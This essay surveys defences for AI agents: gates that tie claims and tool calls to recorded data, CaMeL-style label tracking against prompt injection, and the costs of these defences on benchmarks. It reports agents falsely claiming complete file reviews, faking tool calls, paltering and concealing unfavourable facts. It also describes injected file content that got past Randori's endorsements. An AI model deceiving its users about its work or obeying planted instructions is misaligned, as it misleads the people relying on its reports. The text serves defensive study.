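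Everyday office work usually has no such score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

### When the user supplies the weights

A system can give some advice under a strict rule if the user supplies the goals and a program does the ranking. Suppose a patient is choosing between two drugs, and a program scores each from 0 to 100:

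| | Pain relief | Freedom from side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 80 | 40 |
| Drug B | 60 | 70 |

If the patient gives pain relief a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and side effects the remaining 1 − w, the totals are

A = 80w + 40(1 − w)

B = 60w + 70(1 − w).

With equal weights, B wins by 65 to 60. A wins if w is above 0.6. The gate can release both facts, and from the second the patient can see how much their priorities would have to change to reverse the result. The tool record includes the weights, so an auditor can check that they match what the patient gave.

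However, the patient's weights have meaning only in relation to particular scales. Suppose zero on the side-effect scale stood for death instead of severe nausea. Both drugs would then score much higher, say 88 for A and 94 for B, although the drugs had not changed. With equal weights, A would now rank first, by 84 to 77. A patient's statement that relief and side effects matter equally is therefore not enough to determine the ranking, and whoever sets the scales may decide it without noticing.

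Adding the scores also assumes that enough pain relief can make up for any side effect, but a concert pianist might refuse every drug that causes a tremor, however well it works. The program can apply that condition once someone has entered it, but it can't add missing options or considerations. If no one has listed physiotherapy, the patient won't hear about it. Past outcomes could supply the weights for the formulas that Meehl studied, but no outcome can establish how much this patient should care about relief.

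The model could guess the weights, but that would bring back the judgement that the gate was meant to exclude, and it might guess badly. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants.

People often seek advice because they don't yet know their own priorities, and a good doctor helps by asking the right questions. A gate allows a model to ask such questions too. "Would you accept a slight tremor if it meant sleeping through the night?" makes no recommendation, and trial records can supply the facts it presupposes about the drug. The model still has to judge that the question is worth asking.

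## Agents whose actions must trace to approved data

Once the patient has chosen a drug, an assistant could order it. An order isn't true or false, but each value in it, such as the dose, the pharmacy or the bank card, has a source. The rule extends to actions by requiring that every value an agent passes to a tool come from a source approved for that use.

A tool record alone doesn't establish that an action is approved. If an email contains a bank account number, the record of the email search supports the claim that the email gives this number, but that doesn't mean the agent should send money there. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send a report to the contact at a partner company. The agent can use a trusted directory to identify the contact as Alice. If a document says to copy in Bob, the agent can't add him as a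 recipient on that basis, but it may use facts from the document in the report.

Actions also use up permission. Repeating a supported claim does no harm, but an agent with permission to buy one item must not buy two. If it passes the job to two other agents and limits each to one item, both can obey their limits and still buy two items between them. Retrying a purchase that timed out creates the same risk, because the first order may have gone through. Zhou and Zhang propose that software reserve the permission before the purchase and track any order whose outcome is unknown.

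### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind presented in 2025, applies the rule to agents that use tools such as email and banking. It is a defence against prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text it was only meant to read. It has two language models and an interpreter, the program that runs the agent's plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a short task in which the agent finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting.

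1. The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the data. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. This plan has three lines: read the channel, extract Bob's address, and send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the messages with provenance labels, which record where the messages came from and who may read them. The planning model never sees the messages.
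3. A second model reads the messages and returns an address. It has no tools, so if a message misleads it, it can return a wrong address but can't send anything.
4. The interpreter stores the address with labels that trace it back to the messages.
5. Before sending, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short piece of ordinary code. The policy examines the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or refuses the call and gives a reason.

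The words "Meeting at 3pm" count as trusted because they are part of the plan, which the planning model wrote from the user's request. The address came from messages that other people wrote. One example policy from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids direct messages to an untrusted recipient. Under that policy, the agent can't write to Bob, even if it has the right address.

In CaMeL, as in a gate for claims, ordinary software makes the decision and the model can't override it. CaMeL checks where a value came from, whereas a gate for claims checks whether a record supports a statement. CaMeL would therefore accept an out-of-date account number if it came from an approved address book.

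### Planning before seeing the data

The planning model has to write code for outputs it hasn't seen, so it must know their format in advance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a full description of the output format to every tool in two benchmarks before CaMeL agents performed reasonably well. Ordinary agents don't need these descriptions because they look at an output before deciding what to do with it. The descriptions only have to be written once for each set of tools, so they add little work.

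A larger problem arises when the next step depends on what is in the data. Suppose a user asks for the total of March's invoices, and the folder contains a note that half of them are in an archive. An ordinary agent would open the archive, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for this. Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues found had this cause. In several other runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The agent that had requested the data had already fixed its plan, so it used the wrong data without detecting the error.

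These tests used teams in which one agent assigns jobs to specialists. Each specialist treats the message it receives as a user's request. If the first agent copies text from a web page into that message, the text loses its label, and the specialist's planning model treats it as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with an extension, multi-CaMeL, that sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The data keep their labels, and the specialist's planning model can refer to them by name but can't read them.

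They switched off all policies, so the results measure the cost of planning first, without any label checks on tool calls. These are the shares of 112 industrial maintenance tasks that each team completed:

| Model | Ordinary agents | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 82% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 64% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 55% | 51% |
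| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64% | 21% | 27% |

Models lost an average of 22 percentage points with CaMeL, and the weakest model lost the most. Better models seem to anticipate more of what the data may contain, although Fable 5 lost 21 points and GPT-5.5 lost only 5.

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the further loss from multi-CaMeL as modest. That description fits the 3-point average loss in this table better than the results on their other benchmark, which adapts AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks, for teams of agents. On that benchmark, GPT-5.5's score fell from 87% to 73% with CaMeL and to 66% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-4.1's score fell from 78% to 38% and then to 25%.

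Fixing a plan in advance lets software check it before any step runs. Suppose a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect that the approval was missing only when the plan reached the disconnection, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, works out every order in which the plan's steps could run and checks that approval always comes before disconnection. If it finds a path without approval, it describes that path to the planning model, which can then add the missing step. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

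### How labels spread

A value that depends on several inputs inherits the most restrictive label among them. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write a label as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the value and t is its level of trust. Two labels combine as

(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂)).

Only people allowed to read both inputs may read the result, and the result is only as trusted as the less trusted input. Ren's evidence grades for claims follow a similar rule.

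In an invented example, a manager named Ana wants an agent to work out how many units to reorder and tell the supplier. The agent takes four steps:

1. It reads a stock list that the company shares with the supplier. The warehouse has 200 units.
2. It reads the sales database, which only Ana and the finance team may see. The company sells 1,080 units a quarter, so it needs 880 more.
3. It reads a website that forecasts 5% more demand. Expected sales rise to 1,134, and the reorder to 934.
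4. It reads Ana's private notes, which set a spending limit of $60,000. At $60 each, 934 units cost $56,040, so the number stays at 934.

Changing the budget requires a trusted number that the finance team may read. The label after each step determines what the agent may do with its result:

| Step | Result | Who may read it | Trusted | Tell the supplier | Change the budget | Tell finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
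| 1 | 200 | Ana, finance, supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 880 | Ana, finance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 934 | Ana, finance | No | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | 934 | Ana | No | No | No | No |

By the end, the agent can show the number only to Ana. At no point after step 1 could it have told the supplier how much to send, so it can't finish the job she gave it.

The last restriction matters even though Ana's notes didn't change the number, because they could have changed it. If her limit had been $50,000, the agent would have cut the order to 833 units, so anyone who sees 934 and knows how the agent calculated it can infer that her limit is at least $56,040.

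Labels have to follow decisions as well as calculations. If the agent emails the finance team only when Ana's notes mention a pay cut, the email reveals something about the notes regardless of its text. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) presents an agent that handles this by giving every action that depends on a condition the label of the data that decides the condition.

Labels spread faster in some designs than in others. CaMeL labels each value separately, so after step 4 the agent could still send the finance team the 934 it had calculated in step 3. APPA, built by Kravchenko and colleagues, keeps one label for everything the agent has read. Once the agent had read Ana's notes, their restrictions would apply to all its later actions.

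### What the label checks cost

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, measured the cost of CaMeL's policies on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo. They ran each task three times with two models. They also tested their own agent, Randori, with its label checks always on. These are the numbers of successful runs out of 48:

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
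|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 | 18 |
| Randori | 36 | 31 |

Turning on the policies cut CaMeL's success rate from 67% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2, and from 71% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. Nobody attacked the agents in these runs, so the policies made more tasks fail without preventing any attacks. The policies' value depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do.

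Randori runs in LLMbda, a small programming language that Garby and colleagues designed for AI agents. They used Lean to prove that untrusted data can't affect trusted results in any LLMbda program unless the program explicitly allows it, though such data may still affect whether the program finishes. The proofs cover the interpreter that actually calls the language model. CaMeL has no such proof, and Garby and colleagues found that its labels miss some dependencies that pass through conditions. CaMeL's policies also blocked many legitimate tasks.

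Like CaMeL, Randori makes its plan before reading any real data, but it first tests the plan on a simulated bank, whose replies it can trust, and repairs the plan until it works. It then runs the plan on the real accounts.

Randori's results show that an agent with a verified interpreter and working label checks can complete about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does without policies. They don't show that formal verification prevents task failures, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can make exceptions to its own label checks. There were also only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points either way, and 36 successes can't be distinguished from 32.

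Other systems have lost a similar share of their tasks. SPA, using a small OpenAI model, completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks without label checks and 29% with them. Garby and colleagues report that completed chat tasks fell from 15 of 21 to 8 with TypeGuard, which enforces comparable policies. In each of these tests, including both of CaMeL's, the checks reduced the number of tasks completed by 44% to 47%. This agreement is limited evidence because all the tasks came from AgentDojo, and many of them require an agent to act on something it has just read.

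The label check stopped about 53% of SPA's runs, usually because the plan passed a tool's output to an action that required trusted data. The planning model gets only one attempt, so it may have missed an acceptable plan for some of these tasks. Girrens and Wang also tried hiding the descriptions of the installed tools from the planning model. The model had to invent the tools it needed, and software then looked for real ones that matched. Even without label checks, this version completed only 14% of tasks, mainly because the matching failed.

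Letting the model see each result before choosing its next step seems to help it complete more tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes an agent that works this way and completed 59 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, compared with 29 for an adapted version of CaMeL. But of the two, only CaMeL stopped every attack in the test.

### Rearranging the agents

A designer can slow the spread of labels by dividing the work among several agents, so that the one that reads private data isn't the one that writes to suppliers. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested how much this can help, using a simulation with no language model. The simulation represents a task as a set of tool calls, typically 20, some of which depend on others, and divides them among 5 to 20 agents. Some calls return sensitive data, and an agent that receives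 any, even just to pass it on, treats everything it does afterwards as sensitive.

They measured the share of tool calls that either brought in sensitive data or ran after the agent had become sensitive. Three changes reduced it:

- Direct links between agents meant that fewer agents had to pass on data meant for someone else.
- More agents meant that each sensitive result affected a smaller part of the work.
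- Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents kept the others clear.

Direct links and extra agents make the system harder to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 links between them and 20 agents have 190. Even when the links matched a task's needs exactly, labels still spread. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone can't prevent the loss and that agents also need a safe way to remove labels.

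That conclusion partly follows from how they built the simulation. It has no way to remove a label, and a call that depends on sensitive data counts as a loss by definition. The simulation also counts calls that carry a sensitive label as losses, though a real policy would allow many of them. It is more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting how many tasks a real system would lose. But Ana's request supports the conclusion, because the order depends on sales figures that the supplier may not see, however many agents share the work.

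### Relaxing a label on purpose

Before relaxing a label, an agent can look for a plan that doesn't need an exception. Zhou and Zhang point out that two plans for the same task may require different permissions, for example if one processes records on the user's computer and the other sends them to an outside service. In Ana's case, the agent could leave her notes out of the calculation, tell her that the order costs $56,040, and let her compare this with her limit. The finance team could then see the number, but the message to the supplier would still need an exception.

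*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established kinds of exception. Declassification releases selected restricted data, as when Ana lets the agent tell this supplier the number 934 but not the sales figures behind it. Endorsement lets the agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. For example, someone in finance might check the website's 5% forecast and accept it for this quarter's budget.

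Randori lets the planning model write exceptions to strict labels, called endorsements, into its plan before any outside data can influence it. Three of the 16 banking tasks need them because the agent must read a file and act on its contents, which strict labels make impossible. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, successful runs fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. CaMeL with policies had 18 successful runs with MiMo-v2.5, so endorsement accounts for less than half of Randori's lead over it.

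Endorsement let through 2 of the 1,296 attacks on Randori. In both cases, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file said, and someone had replaced the file. Labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one in the same file, so they can only allow or forbid all payments based on that file.

Asking a person each time is safer if the person has time to check. Prudentia, another system that Zhou and Zhang discuss, is meant to save some of that time by showing the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can choose a plan that needs fewer approvals.

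### Recovering from a blocked action

A user who sees only "access denied" can't tell whether the task is impossible or needs one signature. APPA responds to a blocked call with a list of ways to proceed. Before each call, it works out what label the agent would have afterwards. This matters for tools that read and send in a single call, such as one that fetches a confidential ledger and emails it. If the call would break a policy, APPA searches for permitted remedies:

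- The agent completes a missing step that has to come first.
- A person or an approved program authorizes this exact call, once.
- Approved software changes the data, for example by removing personal details.
- The agent reads the data in a separate branch, a temporary copy of itself.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more data can never lift a block on releasing information, because each new input can only add restrictions. An agent that can't send Ana's number to the supplier therefore won't gain permission by consulting another database. More data can help support a claim, however, as when Bronder's software rescued unsupported answers by fetching the missing table entry.

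A branch protects the main agent's label. For example, a support agent may need details from a public website where anyone can report faults. If the main agent read the page, it could no longer update internal databases. It therefore creates a branch that reads the page and may return only a ticket number, a severity from a fixed list and the name of a component. The software checks the format, passes on the three values and discards the branch. To refund a customer later, the agent needs a manager's approval, which covers only that refund.

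The fixed format limits what the branch can return, but the values may still be false. For example, the page could mislead the branch into reporting a serious fault as minor. Zhou and Zhang describe a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a draft is approved for release. That one word can determine whether confidential data leave the company, so the system must also check that the source has the authority to approve the release. In APPA, the people who deploy the system decide in advance whether to treat a branch's values as trusted.

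Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on 20 simulated company tasks, with ten runs of each. Agents using it completed 88% to 90% of the runs, depending on the model, compared with 90% to 92.5% without protection. With GPT-5.6 Luna, success fell from 88% to 56.5% without branches and to 35% without the suggested remedies. Most of the loss in this test therefore came from agents having no way to continue after a refusal.

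The researchers designed those tasks to test labels and recovery, so the tasks suit APPA. They didn't use AgentDojo, so their figures aren't directly comparable with CaMeL's. Someone also has to describe what each tool reads and sends, and decide in advance who may approve what.

APPA lost more on an outside benchmark, where it completed 71 of 150 tasks involving an agent's stored memories across three models. A version of Microsoft's FIDES, another label-based system, completed all 150, but Kravchenko and colleagues had set it up without checks on what passed from memory to the user. When they repeated the tasks with prompts that encouraged agents to follow instructions in the data, 103 of 150 attacks succeeded against the FIDES version and none succeeded against APPA.

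## What the rule protects against and what it leaves open

Users usually learn what an agent did from the agent's own report. Software can compare that report with a log of the agent's tool calls, so the rule can catch made-up results and false claims of finished work, both of which are common.

### Agents that report work they haven't done

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as vetting 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off or auditing the security of a billing service. The files in each job were short enough for every model to process at once, so the agents could have read everything. The instructions did not pressure them to lie and asked them to report how they had scoped the review.

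Software counted a file as opened if at least one line found only in that file appeared in a tool's output. Even by this generous measure, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A language model then compared each report with the count:

| What the agent did | Runs | Would a gate block a false claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | There is none about coverage |
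| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | There is none about coverage |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | No, because the report makes no such claim |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | Yes |

A gate with the same log could block the 409 false claims, about two thirds of the 622 misleading reports, without losing any true statement. Its success would vary by model, since all 36 of Claude Opus 5's misleading reports contained an explicit false claim, but only 8 of Grok 4.6's 62 did. For reports that mislead by omission, ordinary software could add its own line to each, such as "opened 171 of 240 files".

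The false claims mattered because the researchers had planted defects in the files, including a billing service that stored full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Deleting the false claim wouldn't reveal the defects the agent missed, but the user would know to look for them, or the software could send the agent back to the unopened files.

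A record that an agent opened a file doesn't establish that the agent read it properly. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. In a separate test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof. In some of its reports, the model restated the faulty step in a corrected form, approved the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line. A gate could block the claim of line-by-line checking only if it required a record of the checking itself, such as a proof assistant's output.

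Smyth and colleagues also told some agents to split the work with other agents, which increased the average share of files opened from 87% to 97%. As a result, false claims of a complete review fell from 34.5% of all runs to 16.3%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that didn't mention being incomplete rose from 20% to 44%.

Training has not solved the problem either. OpenAI attributed earlier false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it began rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs. A gate relies on the log instead of the model's honesty, but models can fake tool calls. Smyth and colleagues note that the evaluator METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. METR found faked tool calls in at least 96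 of about 1,300 transcripts. Signed receipts like those in Basu's system guard against such forgery.

These rates come from only five jobs, which the researchers made demanding and refined mainly by testing Claude Opus. Agents probably overclaim less on short, easy tasks.

### Errors with a valid citation

A gate that blocks every invented record can still release false or misleading claims that cite genuine ones. These invented examples would all pass:

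| What is wrong | Claim that passes | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| The query | "Customers placed 1,080 orders", from a query that left out cancelled orders | Comparing the query with the question |
| The source | "Each order costs $60 to fill", from a price list that expired in March | The list's date, or a newer list |
| The link between data and claim | "Sales were 108", from a column that holds shipments | Checking what the column means |
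| The selection | "Returns fell in May", when they rose in every other month | A query that covers the whole year |

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a wrong query with serious consequences. A language model had to write code to predict which families would be reported to child welfare services again if staff did not follow up the first report. Its code used data from all past cases, including those staff had followed up. If the follow-up had prevented some repeat reports, the program would underestimate the risk of not following up similar cases. The model nevertheless described the program to the user as ranking cases by risk "if a case were not screened in". A record of the program's output would be genuine and repeatable, so a gate that checked only the numbers would release the ranking with the false description.

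Newer models are much less likely to make misleading claims about what their code did. When the instructions explained the context, 8.1% of responses from an initial set of models made such claims, compared with 0.15% from a set of frontier models. With no guidance on method, the shares were 3.8% and 1.1%.

Better models and fresher data can reduce the first three kinds of error in the table. The sentence about May is different because it is true, but a system that selects facts this way still gives a false impression.

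### What a listener can infer from silence

Economists have a theory of speakers who may withhold evidence but can't falsify it. It goes back to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarizes the main argument, known as unravelling, that such a speaker ends up disclosing everything.

Suppose an assistant on a used-car website works for the seller and may either quote the car's inspection report or say nothing about it. The report shows whether the car is worth $3,000, $6,000 or $9,000, which are equally likely. The buyer knows the report exists and offers what the car is worth on average, given what the assistant has said.

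1. If assistants never quoted the report, the buyer would offer $6,000. The seller of a $9,000 car would do better by having the assistant quote it.
2. Silence would then mean that the car is worth $3,000 or $6,000, so the buyer would offer $4,500. The seller of a $6,000 car would now want to quote the report too.
3. Silence would then mean that the car is worth $3,000, and the seller of the worst car would gain nothing by hiding the report.

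A sceptical buyer can therefore work out the value of every car, even though the assistant is free to stay silent. Kevin Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a course at Stanford, proves the same result for values that vary continuously. If this result applied to AI assistants, misleading selection would be a minor problem, since users could assume that anything left out was bad.

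### When the speaker may have no evidence

The argument fails if the assistant might have no report to quote. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not reduce their firms' future earnings. In its model, managers may have no information and can't prove that they have none, so investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

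Let q be the chance that the seller has an inspection report. Sellers with a $6,000 or $9,000 report still quote it, so silence comes from sellers with a $3,000 report (probability q/3) and from sellers without one (probability 1 − q), whose cars are worth $6,000 on average. After silence, the buyer offers

(3,000 × q/3 + 6,000 × (1 − q)) / (q/3 + 1 − q).

| Chance that the seller has a report | Offer after silence |
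|---|---|
| 100% | $3,000 |
| 90% | $3,750 |
| 60% | $5,000 |
| 30% | $5,625 |

At 60%, a seller who hides a bad report gains $2,000. Sellers who really have no report lose, because the buyer offers $5,000 for cars worth $6,000 on average.

An assistant behind a gate is often in the position of Dye's managers. If it replies "no supported answer is available" to a question about a loan's early repayment fee, the bank may have no record of the fee, the search may have failed, or the gate may have rejected a correct answer. The model may also have found the fee and left it out. Non-answers with innocent causes are common, and Worledge and colleagues recorded some even when the system had relevant sources.

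A stricter gate makes it easier for a system to hide something, because it produces more innocent silences and so makes each silence less suspicious. A count of lost answers leaves out this harm, which matters most when the company that runs the assistant has an interest in the answer.

Unlike Dye's managers, software can prove that it searched and found nothing. If the reply includes a signed record of that search, the user can distinguish missing evidence from withheld evidence. But a model that chooses its own searches can avoid the one that would find the fee. For important questions, the designer would have to specify which searches always run and have ordinary software report why no answer appeared.

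A system that never makes a false claim must withhold some true ones. Panigrahy and Sharan prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that, under strict definitions, a system can't combine three properties: it never makes a false claim (though it may abstain), people trust it to be accurate, and it always reasons at least as well as a person. The sentence "This system will never assert this sentence" is a simple example of the conflict. If the system asserted it, the sentence would be false, so an accurate system never asserts it, which makes it true. A person who trusts the system can work this out and assert the sentence, but the system can't assert it. Few users will ever need that sentence, so the practical loss is small.

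### How often models mislead with true statements

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. In an example from their tests, an assistant praises an investment fund's strong past returns and omits its high risks.

In their main test, an assistant helped people choose between products whose features only the assistant could see. Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after training that rewarded replies users liked. The training increased paltering by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. They then estimated how much each behaviour reduced the value that users got from their choices:

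| Behaviour | Effect before training | Effect after training |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |

A gate would have blocked the unverified claims, but after training the paltering did about 1.7 times as much damage. The results may not carry over to current models, which are far larger and trained differently. On two other sets of questions, paltering rose by only 7.9% and 4.1%. People disagreed a lot about which replies were misleading, although the language model that labelled the replies matched the majority's view in 70% to 90% of cases.

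Other tests have found that models often conceal things without lying. In one set of scenarios in *AI-LieDar* (2024), GPT-4o concealed information in 47% of cases and stated something false in 13%.

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, tested what happens when a model knows that someone will check its claims. One model, the sender, knew 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. It tried to impress a second model, the receiver, which had to estimate the facts and could check a few of them. In an extra experiment with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver, the sender invented and exaggerated much more when there were no checks. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing facts but began leaving out unfavourable ones.

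The checks helped even though the sender adapted to them. The receiver's estimates were most accurate when it saw the truth about everything mentioned and least accurate with no checks. However, the experiment used only one pair of models, and the sender was instructed to pursue its own interests. An ordinary assistant may not have such instructions.

In the main version of the game, receivers showed little of the scepticism that unravelling requires. With 24 facts, senders left out at least half of the information, weighted by importance. As receivers, three of the five models guessed almost exactly the average for whatever was missing. This may have been reasonable, since senders lost a little for each claim they made and so had an innocent reason for silence. But a sender could hide bad news and lose almost nothing by it.

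### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

A gate checks whether a statement has support, not what people do with it. Correct, well-cited instructions for making a poison would pass. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious check that covers the effects of an AI's outputs. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings.
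- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks a proof, or another form of quantitative assurance, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

If an AI planned how to run an electricity grid, for example, the world model would predict how each plan affects the temperature of the power lines, and the specification would set a maximum. The verifier would accept a plan only if it came with a proof that the lines stay below that maximum, or that the chance of exceeding it is very small.

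Critics doubt that anyone can write the first two parts well enough. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. On this view, a proof about the grid is only as good as the model of the grid, and biology and human society are much harder to model. Nora Ammann replies to Dickson and several other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

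Ammann answers that a world model can be useful without being exact. It may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. A monitor can compare the predictions with live readings and switch to a simpler, safer controller if the readings contradict them. In one design, the proof needs to show only that this backup could still take over after the next couple of steps, not that the AI's whole plan is safe.

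Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, wrote in a comment on Ammann's post that a monitor "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This objection seems too strong, because the proof assumes that the world model is right and the monitor tests that assumption. But the objection does show that "guaranteed" overstates what the method can do, since a monitor may detect an error too late.

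The two sides disagree most sharply about DNA synthesis machines, which could in principle make a dangerous virus. The critics argue that proving a virus harmless would require simulating its effects on an entire human body. Ammann proposes testing only whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell, which means modelling just a tiny patch of the cell's surface. This test would also block some useful gene therapies. Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and that we don't know what much of our own RNA does.

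Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the original proposal, suggests avoiding the biology by having experts approve a list of safe DNA sequences and using verified software to block the production of any others. This resembles a gate with a list of approved tools. It is much easier to specify, but people still have to judge which sequences are safe, and researchers have to wait for approval of each new one.

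The two sides largely agree about chatbots. Ammann thinks natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. One commenter asked how anyone could write a reliable model of human psychology, and a proof that an assistant never misleads would seem to need one. For example, whether "strong past returns" misleads a customer depends on what they already know about risk.

One of Ammann's ideas could still reduce misleading selection. If the verifier also required a proof that an answer is the only correct one, the AI could only give that answer or decline. This could work for "What were second-quarter sales?" but not for "Tell me about this car", which has many correct answers.

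In the comments on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds dismissed the whole programme as "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Ammann had predicted that AI would soon make proofs much less work to write, and results from 2026, such as Claude's security proofs for open-source libraries, support that prediction. Securing critical software was one of the main benefits Ammann expected. Hatfield-Dodds also favours verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety.

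The 2026 results are a weaker answer to Dickson's objection. A proof about a software library needs a model of a processor, which engineers designed to follow written rules. We have no such rules for a virus or a customer, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't supply them. The child welfare study found that AI models have become better at writing code that matches a stated goal, which should help with writing specifications. But someone still has to state the goal, as the researchers did in that study.

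## Pressure to loosen the rule and what resists it

Developers who rely on users' reactions hear a lot about the answers a gate withholds and very little about the errors it prevents. For example, a customer who asks a bank's assistant about an early repayment fee might read "no supported answer is available." The customer knows that an answer is missing, but not whether the gate stopped the assistant from giving the wrong fee.

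### How a useful gate comes to look useless

In the invented example, a model makes 90 right claims and 10 wrong ones, and a gate releases 60 of the right ones and 1 of the wrong ones. If a wrong claim cancels the value of five right ones, the output is worth 55 right claims with the gate and 40 without it.

But users can mark an assistant down only for errors they notice. If they notice a share d of the errors, and a wrong claim cancels c right ones, the gate looks worth having only when

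9cd > 30.

With c at 5, users have to notice more than two thirds of the errors:

| Share of errors noticed | Apparent value with the gate | Apparent value without it | Gate's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55 | 40 | +15 |
| 67% | 57 | 57 | 0 |
| 50% | 57.5 | 65 | −7.5 |
| 20% | 59 | 80 | −21 |

If users notice a fifth of the errors, a developer who follows their ratings will remove the gate and record a gain of 21, when the true result is a loss of 15. Real ratings could be even more misleading, because people who miss an error probably rate the answer as good. In the study by Worledge and colleagues, the annotators who preferred freer answers often lacked the knowledge to check them.

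Users would complain just as much if the gate really had become a burden, so complaints alone don't show which case the developer is facing. For the better model, with 98 right claims and 2 wrong ones, a similar gate broke even only when a wrong claim cancelled about 18 right ones. If a wrong claim actually cancels five, the developer should loosen that gate.

### A tool that can print anything

The best data on how people loosen a rule come from coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for a person's approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people keep clicking "approve" without paying close attention. Users could avoid the prompts by isolating the agent in a sandbox, which took work to configure, or by switching off all approvals.

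According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own exceptions by June 2026, in the form of standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad, since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. The share of users with standing rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

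A list of approved tools for claims has the same weakness. A designer might approve Python, which can serve as a deterministic tool, so that the model can do calculations nobody anticipated. But the model could then run a one-line program that prints "Demand is weakening", store the output and quote it, and even a verbatim gate would release the sentence. To prevent this, the gate has to check how the program derived its output from recorded data, which is much harder than checking the tool's name.

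Exceptions for "obvious" cases are another easy way to loosen a rule. Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched off approvals at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. They presumably made many of these decisions when a prompt interrupted their work.

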